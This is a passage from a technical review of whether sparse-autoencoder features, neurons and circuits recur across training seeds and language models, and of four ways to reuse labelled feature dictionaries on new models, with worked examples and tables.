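The sum penalty gives the most repeatable dictionary and the worst reconstruction. Longer training did not eliminate unstable features in the TopK design, where their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Dictionary size has no consistent effect. Quadrupling it cut the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. The recurrence rate therefore has to be measured on the specific SAE a plan uses.

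Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, dispute the pessimistic reading. They want researchers to treat consistency across runs as a basic requirement, because labels written for one dictionary carry over to the next only if the latents do. They also argue that consistency is possible in theory. If an SAE perfectly reconstructs varied enough data with exactly *k* active latents, and no activation can be described that way twice, then any two runs must find the same dictionary, up to order and scale. On artificial data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time, their TopK SAE reached a mean cosine of 0.97 to the true features, against 0.63 for the sum-penalty design. On real language-model activations, the mean cosine between TopK runs was about 0.80.

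That 0.80 conflicts with the 42% less than it seems to, because the first is a mean and the second is a share. A mean of 0.80 could come from a dictionary in which every latent scores 0.80 and so passes the 0.7 threshold, or from one in which 77% score 0.95 and the rest score 0.30. The theorem's conditions also fail on real models, where reconstruction is imperfect and nobody knows the right dictionary size or the right *k*. The two designs ranked in the opposite order on GPT-2 from their order on Song and colleagues' artificial data.

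The amount of training data can affect how many latents recur even when reconstruction barely changes. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched each to a reference SAE trained on 500 million. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was usually very close to the reference. But for a TopK-type SAE on Google's Gemma-2-2B, the shared latents, by Paulo and Belrose's definition, made up only 2.2% of the dictionary at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents at 5 million tokens, but this agreement was a weak sign of recurrence. In one such pair, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the SAE trained on less data fired on medical terms, while its partner fired on mathematical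 expressions and code.

These rates may even make the method look better than it is. In two of the three example pairs in Ghosh and colleagues' paper, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. Its makers told them that every SAE started from the same seed, and they suspect this explains why an earlier study found good matches between neighbouring layers. Anyone who uses public SAEs to estimate recurrence should check the seeds first.

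Other published rates range from near zero to above 90%. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counted two latents as a match only if they were each other's nearest neighbours with a cosine of at least 0.7, and found that 1.1% to 3.9% matched across seeds. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% over five reruns, but its dictionary had only 15 latents, each covering a broad category of sentence. A dictionary that coarse can be repeatable yet lack the narrow features a safety catalogue would need.

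### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues respond to the instability by arguing that different runs often learn different directions that describe the same part of the activation space. A *subspace* is a flat slice of the space through the origin, such as a plane, and many different sets of directions can span the same one. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine between a direction from the first run and one from the second is 2/3, so no latent passes 0.7.

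They tested whether this mechanism could produce the pattern they saw. In an artificial 32-dimensional dataset, they gave 80 features their own directions and placed another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself still recurred much better than chance. In GPT-2, the main directions of one run's unstable latents accounted for a second run's unstable latents nearly as well as the second run's own main directions did.

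This is good evidence that instability has structure, but the shared subspace in GPT-2 is large. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable latents spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. Two subspaces that big would overlap a great deal by chance. Stronger evidence is that a classifier trained on one run to identify unstable latents by their direction worked almost as well on other runs. The researchers say their results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

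When different runs learn different directions within the same subspace, the effect on a plan depends on how it uses the dictionary. A researcher who wants to remove a concept can remove the whole subspace it occupies, which deletes the same content from every activation regardless of which run the directions came from. This is practical only if the subspace is small, since removing 450 dimensions of GPT-2's activations would wreck the model. A probe trained directly on activations is also safe, because it never uses the dictionary. Labels, monitors and circuit diagrams that depend on individual unstable latents are still not safe. The shared subspace also doesn't strengthen a claim that a model has no feature of some kind, since the same subspace can hold many features.

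Unstable latents may matter less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, and this still damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than switching off the stable ones. The labels of unstable latents also mostly described spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", whereas stable latents had labels such as 'the phrase "so as to"'. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of unstable labels and 11% of stable ones. This is somewhat reassuring for a plan that monitors abstract concepts. But average scores hide the effects of rare features, so a low average impact doesn't show that a particular latent is unimportant.

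Combining several runs can produce a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It had far fewer unstable latents than a single-run SAE and almost the same explained variance. Its labels scored slightly better (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests of removing a concept by switching off latents. Further training made some of its latents less stable, so those less repeatable directions apparently helped somewhat with reconstruction.

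### Retraining the model itself

The best-known test on retrained language models predates most of this work and looked at neurons rather than SAE latents. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran five copies of GPT-2, trained from different seeds, on the same 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in every other copy whose firing correlated with it most strongly. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons together. They called a neuron *universal* if its average best correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

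Of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 (about 1.3%) qualified as universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in the small GPT-2. Most of the universal neurons had a clear meaning. Some fired on one particular word, and others just after a comma or in medical text. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron fired on that letter.

Gurnee and colleagues chose this comparison because it changed so little between models, and they expected the result to be a rough upper bound for larger changes. That holds for neurons, but the 1% to 5% figure is weak evidence about features. Superposition spreads features across neurons, so two models could share a feature that no single neuron in either one represents. The small share is a reason to doubt plans that carry over individual neurons, but it leaves open whether directions and latents repeat.

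The few neurons that recur may matter a good deal. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of retrained models, reports that such neurons emerge early in training and mostly stay universal, and that setting their outputs to zero changes the model's predictions. Zeroing all the other neurons reportedly changed little, which is surprising if they are the great majority, as they were in Gurnee and colleagues' count. *PhysSAE* (2026) found a similar split in small networks that solve physics equations. The directions in its SAEs matched poorly across SAE seeds, with a mean cosine of about 0.35, but by its measure, the causal effects stayed about as localised when the networks themselves were retrained.

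### Recurrence that comes from the text

Two models can also share a feature because they process text in the same language, regardless of what they learned from it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how far SAE results depend on the model being trained. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then had a language model label 100 latents per SAE, and scored how well each label predicted which tokens the latent fired on.

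In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. Labels scored near chance only in a control where each word received a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests the other random networks scored well because an untrained network still gives a word like "lion" the same starting vector each time, and enough of that vector survives the random layers for an SAE to find it. Latents in the random networks, however, tended to fire on one or a few tokens, and they did not respond to a wider range of tokens at later layers as latents in the trained models did.

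When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, labels could still score well, but the share of latents that recurred across SAE seeds fell sharply. Good labels therefore can't show that a latent reflects something the model learned, and recurrence across seeds is better evidence.

Comparing latents across different models by their firing or their labels lacks this safeguard. SAEs for two untrained networks could each have a latent for "lion", and both latents would fire on the same tokens. A researcher can measure this effect by repeating the whole comparison on randomised copies of both models. If 40% of latents match between the trained models and 30% between the randomised copies, most of the apparent recurrence could come from the text. Latents that respond to many different words with a common meaning are better evidence that the two models learned the same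 thing.

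## Reusing a feature dictionary on a new model

Researchers usually train a new SAE for each layer of each new model and label every latent from scratch. Gemma Scope alone has millions of latents. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) call this repeated work a "transparency tax" and estimate that reusing an existing labelled dictionary makes a new model 10 to 100 times cheaper to interpret. Training the dictionary can be the smaller part of the work. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four small language models in about four hours on a single GPU.

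Researchers can reuse a dictionary on a new model in four ways. They can apply it unchanged, which works only if the new model's features lie in the same directions. They can train a second dictionary and match it to the first, which works only to the extent that separate training runs find the same latents. They can fit a linear map between the two models. Or they can train one dictionary jointly on several models and add new models later. Joint training assumes the least because it is designed to find common features, but this also makes its results harder to interpret.

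### Applying the dictionary unchanged

The easiest model to reuse a dictionary on is a chat model. It is a base model (one trained only to predict text) that has been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so a direction learned on the base model may still mean the same thing. Kissane and colleagues tested this in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024) by *splicing*. They replaced the chat model's activations at a middle layer with the base SAE's reconstruction of them, ran the remaining layers and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. On Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base SAE did about as well as an SAE trained on the chat model itself. Chat SAEs also worked on the base models.

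The transfer failed because some tokens, such as the marker that opens a text, have unusually long activation vectors. These made up less than 1% of activations, but the SAEs could not reconstruct them in the other model and the errors spread, so the researchers filtered these tokens out for much of the analysis. Such tokens can also distort averages. If one activation in 200 is 30 times as long as the others, its squared length is 900 times theirs, and it accounts for 900/1,099, or 82%, of the total squared length. Explained variance would then mostly measure how well the SAE reconstructs an unimportant token.

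The transfer failed outright on Gemma v1 2B. Kissane and colleagues found that chat training had changed this model's weights by an unusually large amount for a fine-tuned model, which they think explains the failure. Comparing the weights before and after chat training is therefore a quick way to get early warning of this problem, and it needs no texts or labels.

*DLM-Scope* (2026) extends the test to Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The researchers trained SAEs with identical settings on its base and instruction-tuned versions, then spliced both into the tuned model. The base SAE performed about as well as the tuned one at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but at layer 27, the deepest, the two SAEs affected the model's predictions differently. A dictionary may therefore transfer at some layers of a model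 but not at others.

Engineers also prune models, deleting weights to reduce the compute needed to run them. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* applied Gemma Scope SAEs unchanged to pruned models. On the intact Gemma 3 1B, the SAE explained 0.989 of the variance. This fell only to 0.976 when half the weights were removed with Wanda, a method that accounts for how active each weight's inputs are. Deleting the smallest half of the weights instead left explained variance at 0.923, but the average number of latents firing per token fell from 11.4 to 4.5. A monitor that relies on one particular latent could easily fail even though explained variance remains high. The loss was larger on Gemma 2 2B, where deleting the smallest half of the weights reduced explained variance from 0.733 to 0.467.

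Seed instability does not affect this route, because there is only one dictionary and its labels come with it, but the labels can still become wrong. If chat training led the example model to use its citation direction, (0, −1), for a second purpose, such as marking requests it is about to refuse, the old SAE would reconstruct the activations as well as before, and its latent would still be labeled "citations". Someone would have to read the texts on which the latent now fires to notice the change.

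### Matching two dictionaries after training

If the new model has its own SAE, some labels can still come from the old one, provided researchers can work out which latents correspond. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on related models, such as Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, in four steps:

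1. Run both models on the same texts, and pair each latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other whose firing correlates with it most strongly.
2. Drop the pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, the pairs that have none of their five strongest tokens in common, and the pairs in which several latents share a partner.
3. Write the decoder directions of the surviving latents into two tables, one per model, with each pair in the same row.
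4. Compare the tables using two measures that ignore rotation.

One measure, *singular value canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA), keeps the main directions of variation in each table, finds weighted sums of columns in one table that correlate across rows with weighted sums of columns in the other, and averages the best correlations. The other, *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), computes the distance between every two latents within each model, then measures how similarly the two models rank those distances. The RSA score rises if, for example, the latent for "Monday" is closer to the latent for "Tuesday" than to the one for "rage" in both models.

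Middle layers matched best. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, against 0.009 for randomly paired latents. RSA was only 0.195, still far above its random baseline of 0.0004. SVCCA allows for any linear map between the tables, including one that stretches some directions, but stretching changes the distances that RSA compares. Together, the scores suggest that a linear map can align many of the surviving latents even though their spacing differs.

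Lan and colleagues repeated the SVCCA comparison for groups of latents that respond to words on one theme:

| Theme | Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | Same latents, shuffled pairs | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B | Same latents, shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
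| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Every group scored higher than its shuffled version except countries in the Gemma pair, where the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The groups are small, with only 24 emotion latents in the Pythia pair, and smaller groups tend to score higher by chance.

These results cover only the latents that survived the filters, typically about 20% of pairs and only 7% in a comparison of Llama 3 8B-Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B. Requiring a shared top token also favours latents that respond to particular words. For the Gemma models, the researchers used 22,500 tokens of text, so a latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire about twice, too rarely for a meaningful correlation. They call the features they found "weakly universal" and add that a notable fraction of features belong to only one SAE,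 a result this report classes as partial universality.

The method also requires both models to split text into the same tokens. Ognev and colleagues avoided this requirement by matching stretches of text instead. They trained separate SAEs on four models from different developers and paired each latent with its best-correlated partner in another model. The median correlation was 0.45. Their baseline, a single pair of SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds, reached 0.77, and the best match between individual positions in the models' raw activations gave 0.14. Retraining the SAE alone therefore lowered the correlation from 1 to 0.77, and changing the model lowered it by a further 0.32.

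Matching saves little labelling. If 20% of the latents in a 16,384-latent dictionary have a match, about 3,300 labels can be copied to the new SAE, and about 13,100 of its latents still need new ones. Matching is more useful for measuring how often features recur across models. A reviewer can easily catch a wrong match by checking the copied label against the texts that most strongly activate the target latent.

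### Fitting a map to a labelled dictionary

A high SVCCA score suggests that a linear map could transfer the old dictionary to the new model without training a second SAE. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps (linear maps plus a constant offset) between the residual streams of language models of different sizes, then used them to move SAE weights from a small model to a larger one. Starting from the transferred SAE could cut the compute needed to train the larger model's SAE by up to 50%. An earlier version, *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), states the assumption that both models represent enough features as directions, in similarly organised spaces.

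Puri and colleagues train no SAE on the new model at all. Their reference, which they call a Concept Atlas, is a labelled Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents. They ran 500,000 sentences through both models. Table *C* has a row for each sentence and a column for each atlas latent, and each entry is that latent's highest value in the sentence. Table *S* does the same for the numbers in the new model's activations. They then looked for the table *T* that solves

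minimise ‖S − C·Tᵀ‖² subject to T·Tᵀ = I,

where Tᵀ is *T* with rows and columns swapped, *I* is the identity matrix and each row of *S* and *C* has first been scaled to length 1. This is the *orthogonal Procrustes* problem. The condition allows *T* to rotate or reflect the space but not to stretch it.

Each row of *T* describes one number in the new model's activation, such as the output of one neuron, as a mixture of atlas latents. To find a concept, a researcher picks the atlas latents whose labels fit it, makes a query vector with 1 for each of those latents and 0 for the rest, and computes its cosine with every row. Suppose an atlas has three latents, for chess, dreams and London, and neuron 7's row is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Neuron 7 scores 0.6 on a query for chess, (1, 0, 0), and 1.4/√2 ≈ 0.99 on a query for chess and London, (1, 0, 1). The list of scores over all neurons also works as a steering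 direction in the new model.

Puri and colleagues first tested whether a translated latent picks out the right sentences. For 100 random atlas latents, they ranked held-out sentences by how well each one fitted the translated direction, then checked which sentences made the original latent fire. A sentence that made it fire ranked above one that did not in 81% to 86% of comparisons (the AUROC, for which chance is 50%). Average precision, which depends on how many of the top-ranked sentences made the original latent fire, was 0.36 to 0.49, against 0.046 by chance.

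The difference between these scores matters for monitoring. Suppose 460 of 10,000 sentences contain a concept. A detector that flags 80% of them and 20% of the rest has an AUROC of 0.8. It correctly flags 368 sentences and wrongly flags 1,908, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. Translated latents can suggest where a concept may be, but they need more work before they can serve as alarms.

The second test's result looks much stronger, but it covers only 454 neurons from a layer with more than 12,000. The method was given sentences about whatever a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct responds to and had to find that neuron. It scored 0.97 on a measure that is 1 when the right neuron always ranks first and 0.5 when it always ranks second. The researchers had first discarded the neurons without reliable descriptions and those that did not respond most strongly to their own sentences. They give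 the chance score as 0.015, which is what a random ranking of 454 candidates would produce, so the method apparently had to choose only among those 454. Finding one neuron among all 12,000 would be harder, and the result is little evidence about concepts that a model spreads over many neurons.

The choice of map also mattered. Ordinary linear regression, without the no-stretching condition, scored 0.85 on the same test with 10,000 sentences but 0.03 with 500,000. Overfitting usually shrinks as data grows, so it cannot easily explain the drop. Anyone using a fitted map should test it at the data size they intend to use.

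To test steering, the researchers combined atlas latents into directions for ten everyday topics, such as gardening and video games, and asked a language model whether the steered text was about the topic. The score is the share of the possible improvement achieved at the best steering strength, so it does not measure fluency. Averaged over five layers of Llama, these directions scored 42 and random directions scored 4. The researchers also computed directions for the same topics from labelled example texts, both in the atlas and in Llama itself. The atlas directions scored 32 after translation, and Llama's own scored 38. A concept can therefore keep much of its effect on behaviour after translation. None of the ten topics was a safety concept, although the researchers show one query about secrets and deception that led to relevant neurons in Llama.

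A fitted map returns a match for any query, even one about a concept the new model lacks, because some row of *T* always has the highest cosine. The map may also miss part of the space. The linear maps that Ognev and colleagues fitted between the raw activations of their four models explained 61% of the target's variance on average. Before trusting a translated label, a reviewer should therefore check which texts most strongly activate that direction in the new model.

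### Training one dictionary on several models

Researchers can also train one dictionary for several models from the start, instead of looking for matches afterwards. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* describes a single SAE that takes activations from any of several vision models and reconstructs the activations of all the others. The shared concepts it found ranged from colours and textures to object parts and whole objects. Ognev and colleagues rebuilt the method for language models, where it explained 0.76 of the variance on average. But when latents were selected separately for each model, the median correlation between two models' values for the same latent was zero.

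Their own design, SharedSAE, aims to fix this. They trained it on four base models of one to two billion parameters from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each has its own tokenizer, its own encoder and its own decoder, and all four share 32,768 numbered latents. What they share is the numbering, since each decoder has its own direction for each latent. Training repeats these steps on four million positions in English web text:

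1. Line up the texts. One model may store "1989" as a single token and another as "198" and "9", so the method extends each model's window until all the windows contain the same text, then takes the activation at each window's last token.
2. Run each model's encoder to get an amount for every latent.
3. Choose 128 latents for all four models. Each model's amounts are scaled to the same total length and added up, and the latents with the largest sums win. Half the time, one randomly chosen model picks the latents instead, so that each model learns to use the dictionary alone.
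4. Reconstruct each model's activation from its own amounts on the chosen latents, and reconstruct every other model's activation from them too, after adjusting for scale.

The scaling in step 3 stops one model from dominating. Suppose two models are used to choose one of three latents, and the amounts are (3, 4, 0) for model A and (0, 300, 400) for model B. The raw sum is (3, 304, 400), so the third latent wins because model B's amounts are much larger. Scaled to length 1, the amounts are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), which sum to (0.6, 1.4, 0.8). The second latent, the only one both models use, now wins. In a test without the scaling, Gemma accounted for 93% of the vote.

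The training loss is, apart from a small term that revives latents that never fire,

average error in reconstructing each model from itself + average error in reconstructing each model from each of the others,

where each error is the squared distance divided by the squared length of the true activation.

The shared dictionary alone reconstructed activations almost as well as separate SAEs. Its explained variance averaged 0.803 across models, 96.6% of the 0.831 that separate SAEs achieved. When spliced into the models, it recovered 95.7% of the next-token prediction quality lost by replacing the activations with their average, against 96.3% for separate SAEs. The gap was larger for the full distribution of predicted next tokens, which for Qwen3 shifted two-thirds more with the shared dictionary than with its own SAE (0.309 against 0.186 on the standard measure of divergence).

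The researchers then froze the dictionary and attached new models by training only a new encoder and decoder for each. They did this for each of the four models in turn, after training on the other three, and for models the dictionary had never included. The table gives explained variance as a share of what the new model's own SAE achieves:

| Attached model | New encoder and decoder | New decoder only | Linear map to a model already in the dictionary |
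|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, held out of training | 0.984 | 0.795 | 0.692 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different internal design | 0.972 | 0.881 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.006 | not tested | not tested |
| Hunyuan-1.8B, from another developer | 1.010 | not tested | not tested |

The average over the four held-out models was 0.979, and attaching each took about 45 minutes on one GPU. The linear route uses two fitted maps, from the new model to Qwen3 and back, and both add error to its 0.69. It preserved agreement about when latents fire better than it preserved reconstruction. For the held-out Gemma, the median correlation with the original models was 0.72, against 0.79 with a new encoder. A linear map may be adequate for reading some labels even where it reconstructs badly, but anyone who wants the full dictionary should train an encoder on the target model.

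### How much of the agreement comes from the training

SharedSAE is trained to make its models agree, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of recurrence than agreement between separately trained SAEs. Ognev and colleagues measured the effect by removing the term that rewards one model's latents for reconstructing another's activations. Each model's reconstruction of its own activations barely changed, going from 0.945 to 0.943 of a separate SAE's explained variance. Explained variance for reconstructing other models' activations fell from 0.602 to 0.042. Some agreement remained because latents were still selected jointly across the models, but the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

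The best explanation is that many different dictionaries describe a model almost equally well, as seed instability suggests, and the extra term selects the ones that line up across models. That is enough for someone who only wants to reuse labels, but it is much weaker evidence for strong universality, because the models' features did not have to line up without the extra term. Ognev and colleagues claim only that researchers can learn a shared dictionary for the models they tested.

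Attaching a new model is a partly independent test, since that model had no influence on the frozen dictionary. The new encoder still trains against latents that the original models select, so agreement about which latents fire is still part of the training objective. The result shows that an unseen model's activations contain enough information to predict those latents, and that the latents can reconstruct the activations almost as well as a custom dictionary would. The original three seeds also reached explained variance within 0.003 of each other, but earlier reruns of ordinary SAEs showed that two runs can reconstruct equally well without finding the same latents.

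Some of the agreement could also come from the text, though fewer than 2% of latents respond to a single token, and agreement stayed fairly high (a median correlation of 0.72) on Wikipedia articles, which the dictionary had not been trained on. Repeating the experiment on randomly initialised copies of the models would be a stronger check.

The labels were weaker than the reconstruction. The researchers sampled 100 latents, wrote one label for each and scored it in all four models for clarity, meaning how specific and unambiguous it is. Only 10.6% of the label-model pairs reached their threshold of 0.9. Sharing did not make the labels worse, since the rate for separate SAEs was 4% to 10%. But the study's good semantic scores for shared labels come only from the roughly 40 pairs that reached the threshold. Labels that passed in at least one model averaged 0.85 for clarity across all four.

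In another test, the researchers had 90 latents labeled separately for each of four models, using the texts that activated each latent most strongly in that model. For 88 of the latents, all four labels named the same concept. This is less surprising because the researchers had chosen most of the latents for firing widely and in step across models. Four labels can also agree and still be vague. For example, one latent was labeled "word-initial uppercase fragment" for three models and "class or gourmet" for Llama.

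Latents that share a label can do different jobs in different models. Ognev and colleagues scored latents on what they respond to and on how they affect the output, and found that these scores had correlations of 0.52 and 0.48 between models, so a latent's score in one model accounts for about a quarter of the variation in its score in another. When they strengthened the same latent in two models, the tokens it promoted most overlapped by a median of 0.19, against 0 for mismatched latents. This overlap understates the agreement, since a latent for rock layers promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Even so, a safety team could not assume that switching off a latent would have the same effect in a new model.

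The most worrying result for a safety plan is how few differences the shared dictionary finds. The researchers found only 24 latents, or 0.07% of the dictionary, that respond in just one of the four models, and 21 of those were Gemma's. The models may share almost everything, but the training objective also favours latents that serve all the models, so a feature that matters to only one would probably fall in the fifth of the variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained. A frozen dictionary also has no entry for a feature that a new model has and the older ones lack. The frozen dictionary explained 1.006 times as much variance in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the model's own SAE did, but missing a rare feature learned in chat training would hardly affect that score.

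The models were also small, and the researchers read activations from only one late layer, using only English text. Six of the seven models they attached were base models. The seventh, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, was chat-trained, but its base version was already in the dictionary. It is still unknown whether the method works on models hundreds of times larger, or on a chat model whose base version the dictionary has never included.

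### What each route needs

All four routes eventually need access to the new model's activations, if only to read what the latents do, so none works for outsiders who can see only the model's answers.

| Route | Recurrence needed | Target activations needed to set it up | How a wrong label shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply unchanged | Same features, in the same directions and at a similar scale | None | The latent fires on texts that do not fit its label. Explained variance can stay high |
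| Match two dictionaries | Separate SAEs must find the same latents | Enough to train a full SAE | The copied label does not fit the target latent's strongest texts |
| Fit a linear map | The concept must exist in the target, where one linear function sends it | 500,000 sentences run through both models in Atlas-Alignment | The translated direction picks out the wrong texts. A missing concept still returns a best match |
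| Attach to a shared dictionary | Existing latents must suffice to rebuild the target's activations | Millions of aligned positions in SharedSAE | The label fits the original models but not the target. A feature without a latent shows up only as error |

In every case, a reviewer can test a label by comparing it with what the latent fires on in the target model. If the reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen labels and finds none wrong, the true share of wrong labels is probably below 3%, since a dictionary with 3% wrong labels would pass such a check only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Many labels are vague even on the model they came from, so the reviewer should check the same sample on the source model too. If 40% fail there and 45% fail on the target, reuse has raised the failure rate by about five percentage points. It is better to check every one of the few dozen latents that a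 safety plan relies on.

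## Reusing circuit findings on a larger or different model

A circuit finding explains how several parts of a model work together, while a label on a latent describes only that latent. One of the best-studied examples is *induction*. When a text contains a token A followed by a token B, and A then appears again, language models tend to predict B. In a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, this prediction comes mostly from two *attention heads*, which are parts of a layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The first, the previous-token head, marks each token with the token before it, so B is marked as coming after A. When A appears again, the second, the induction head, finds B by that mark and raises its score as the next token.

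A researcher who has worked this out on one model can hand on three things:

- **The component list**, for example "head 4 in layer 5 and head 1 in layer 6".
- **The algorithm**: mark every token with its predecessor, then look up the token whose predecessor matches the current one.
- **The method**: the experiments that located the heads, which anyone can rerun on another model.

A list of a circuit's components can't be applied to a model with a different number of layers unless someone works out which heads correspond. The circuit's algorithm can recur in entirely different heads. The method used to find the circuit can succeed even if the new model performs the task differently.

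### How small networks combine group elements

The small networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on group operations are the clearest case of the same algorithm recurring without the same components. A *group* is a set of operations, such as the turns of a clock hand or the reorderings of five objects, in which doing any two in a row always gives an operation in the set. Each network received two elements of a group, *a* and *b*, and had to output their combination, *ab*.

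Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks used a *representation* of the group, in the mathematical sense of the word. This is a way of writing each element as a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Turn *a* and *b* into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
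3. For each candidate answer *c*, multiply the result by ρ(c⁻¹), the matrix that undoes *c*, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum, the *trace*, is the score for *c*.

If *c* is the right answer, the last product is the identity matrix. No other matrix in the representation has a larger trace, so no wrong answer can score higher than the right one.

Clock arithmetic shows how this works. On a clock with *n* hours, the matrix for *a* is a rotation by the angle w·a, where w = 360° × k/n and *k* is a whole number:

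ρ(a) = [ cos(w·a)  −sin(w·a) ; sin(w·a)  cos(w·a) ]

The semicolon separates the two rows. Multiplying ρ(a) by ρ(b) gives a top-left entry of

cos(w·a)·cos(w·b) − sin(w·a)·sin(w·b) = cos(w·(a + b)),

so the product is the rotation for a + b. Undoing *c* and taking the trace gives

score(c) = 2·cos(w·(a + b − c)),

which is largest when *c* equals a + b on the clock. Here are the scores for 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, where the right answer is 1:

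| Candidate answer | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 and 12 | 1.73 | −1.73 | 0 |
| 3 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 and 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 6 and 8 | −1.73 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 7 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

With *k* = 1 alone, the right answer leads its neighbours by only 0.27. Adding *k* = 5 widens the lead to 2, so a network benefits from using several values of *k*, which researchers call frequencies.

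A network needs only a few of the frequencies available on a large clock. A clock with 113 hours, one of the groups that Chughtai and colleagues used, has 56. If two networks each learned five of the 56 at random, they would share 0.45 frequencies on average, and about 62% of such pairs would share none. Both networks would run the same algorithm, but knowing one network's frequencies wouldn't help find the other's.

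The researchers tested this account most thoroughly on the network for reordering five objects, which uses two representations. The *sign* representation assigns +1 to a reordering produced by an even number of swaps and −1 to one produced by an odd number. The *standard* representation assigns each reordering a 4-by-4 matrix. Scores computed from these two representations alone accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs. Replacing the outputs with this approximation reduced the network's loss, a measure of its error, by 70%. Removing both representations from the outputs made the network do worse than random guessing.

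They then trained two architectures on seven groups, with four random starting points each, and found the same algorithm every time. The networks varied much more in which representations they learned. Over 50 reruns on the reorderings of five objects, they most often learned the sign and standard representations, sometimes learned others, and never learned the 6-dimensional one. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the simpler networks did, although they had more parameters. The networks learned the sign representation first, but they did not learn the rest in strict order of size, although the researchers had expected them to.

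The results support weak universality and count against the strong form because the algorithm recurred in every rerun but the representations did not.

### When researchers disagree about the algorithm

Even the claim that all these networks share one algorithm is in dispute. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup for reorderings of five and six objects and concluded instead that the neurons sort reorderings into *cosets*, such as the set of all reorderings that put a particular object in a particular position.

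In their account, a typical neuron receives one number from each of the two reorderings, and each number is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The two numbers cancel exactly when the combined reordering puts the neuron's object in the neuron's position, so if the neuron fires, the object must be somewhere else. The neuron is also silent when the sum is negative, so another neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases. Neurons for all 25 pairs of object and position can then rule out every wrong answer.

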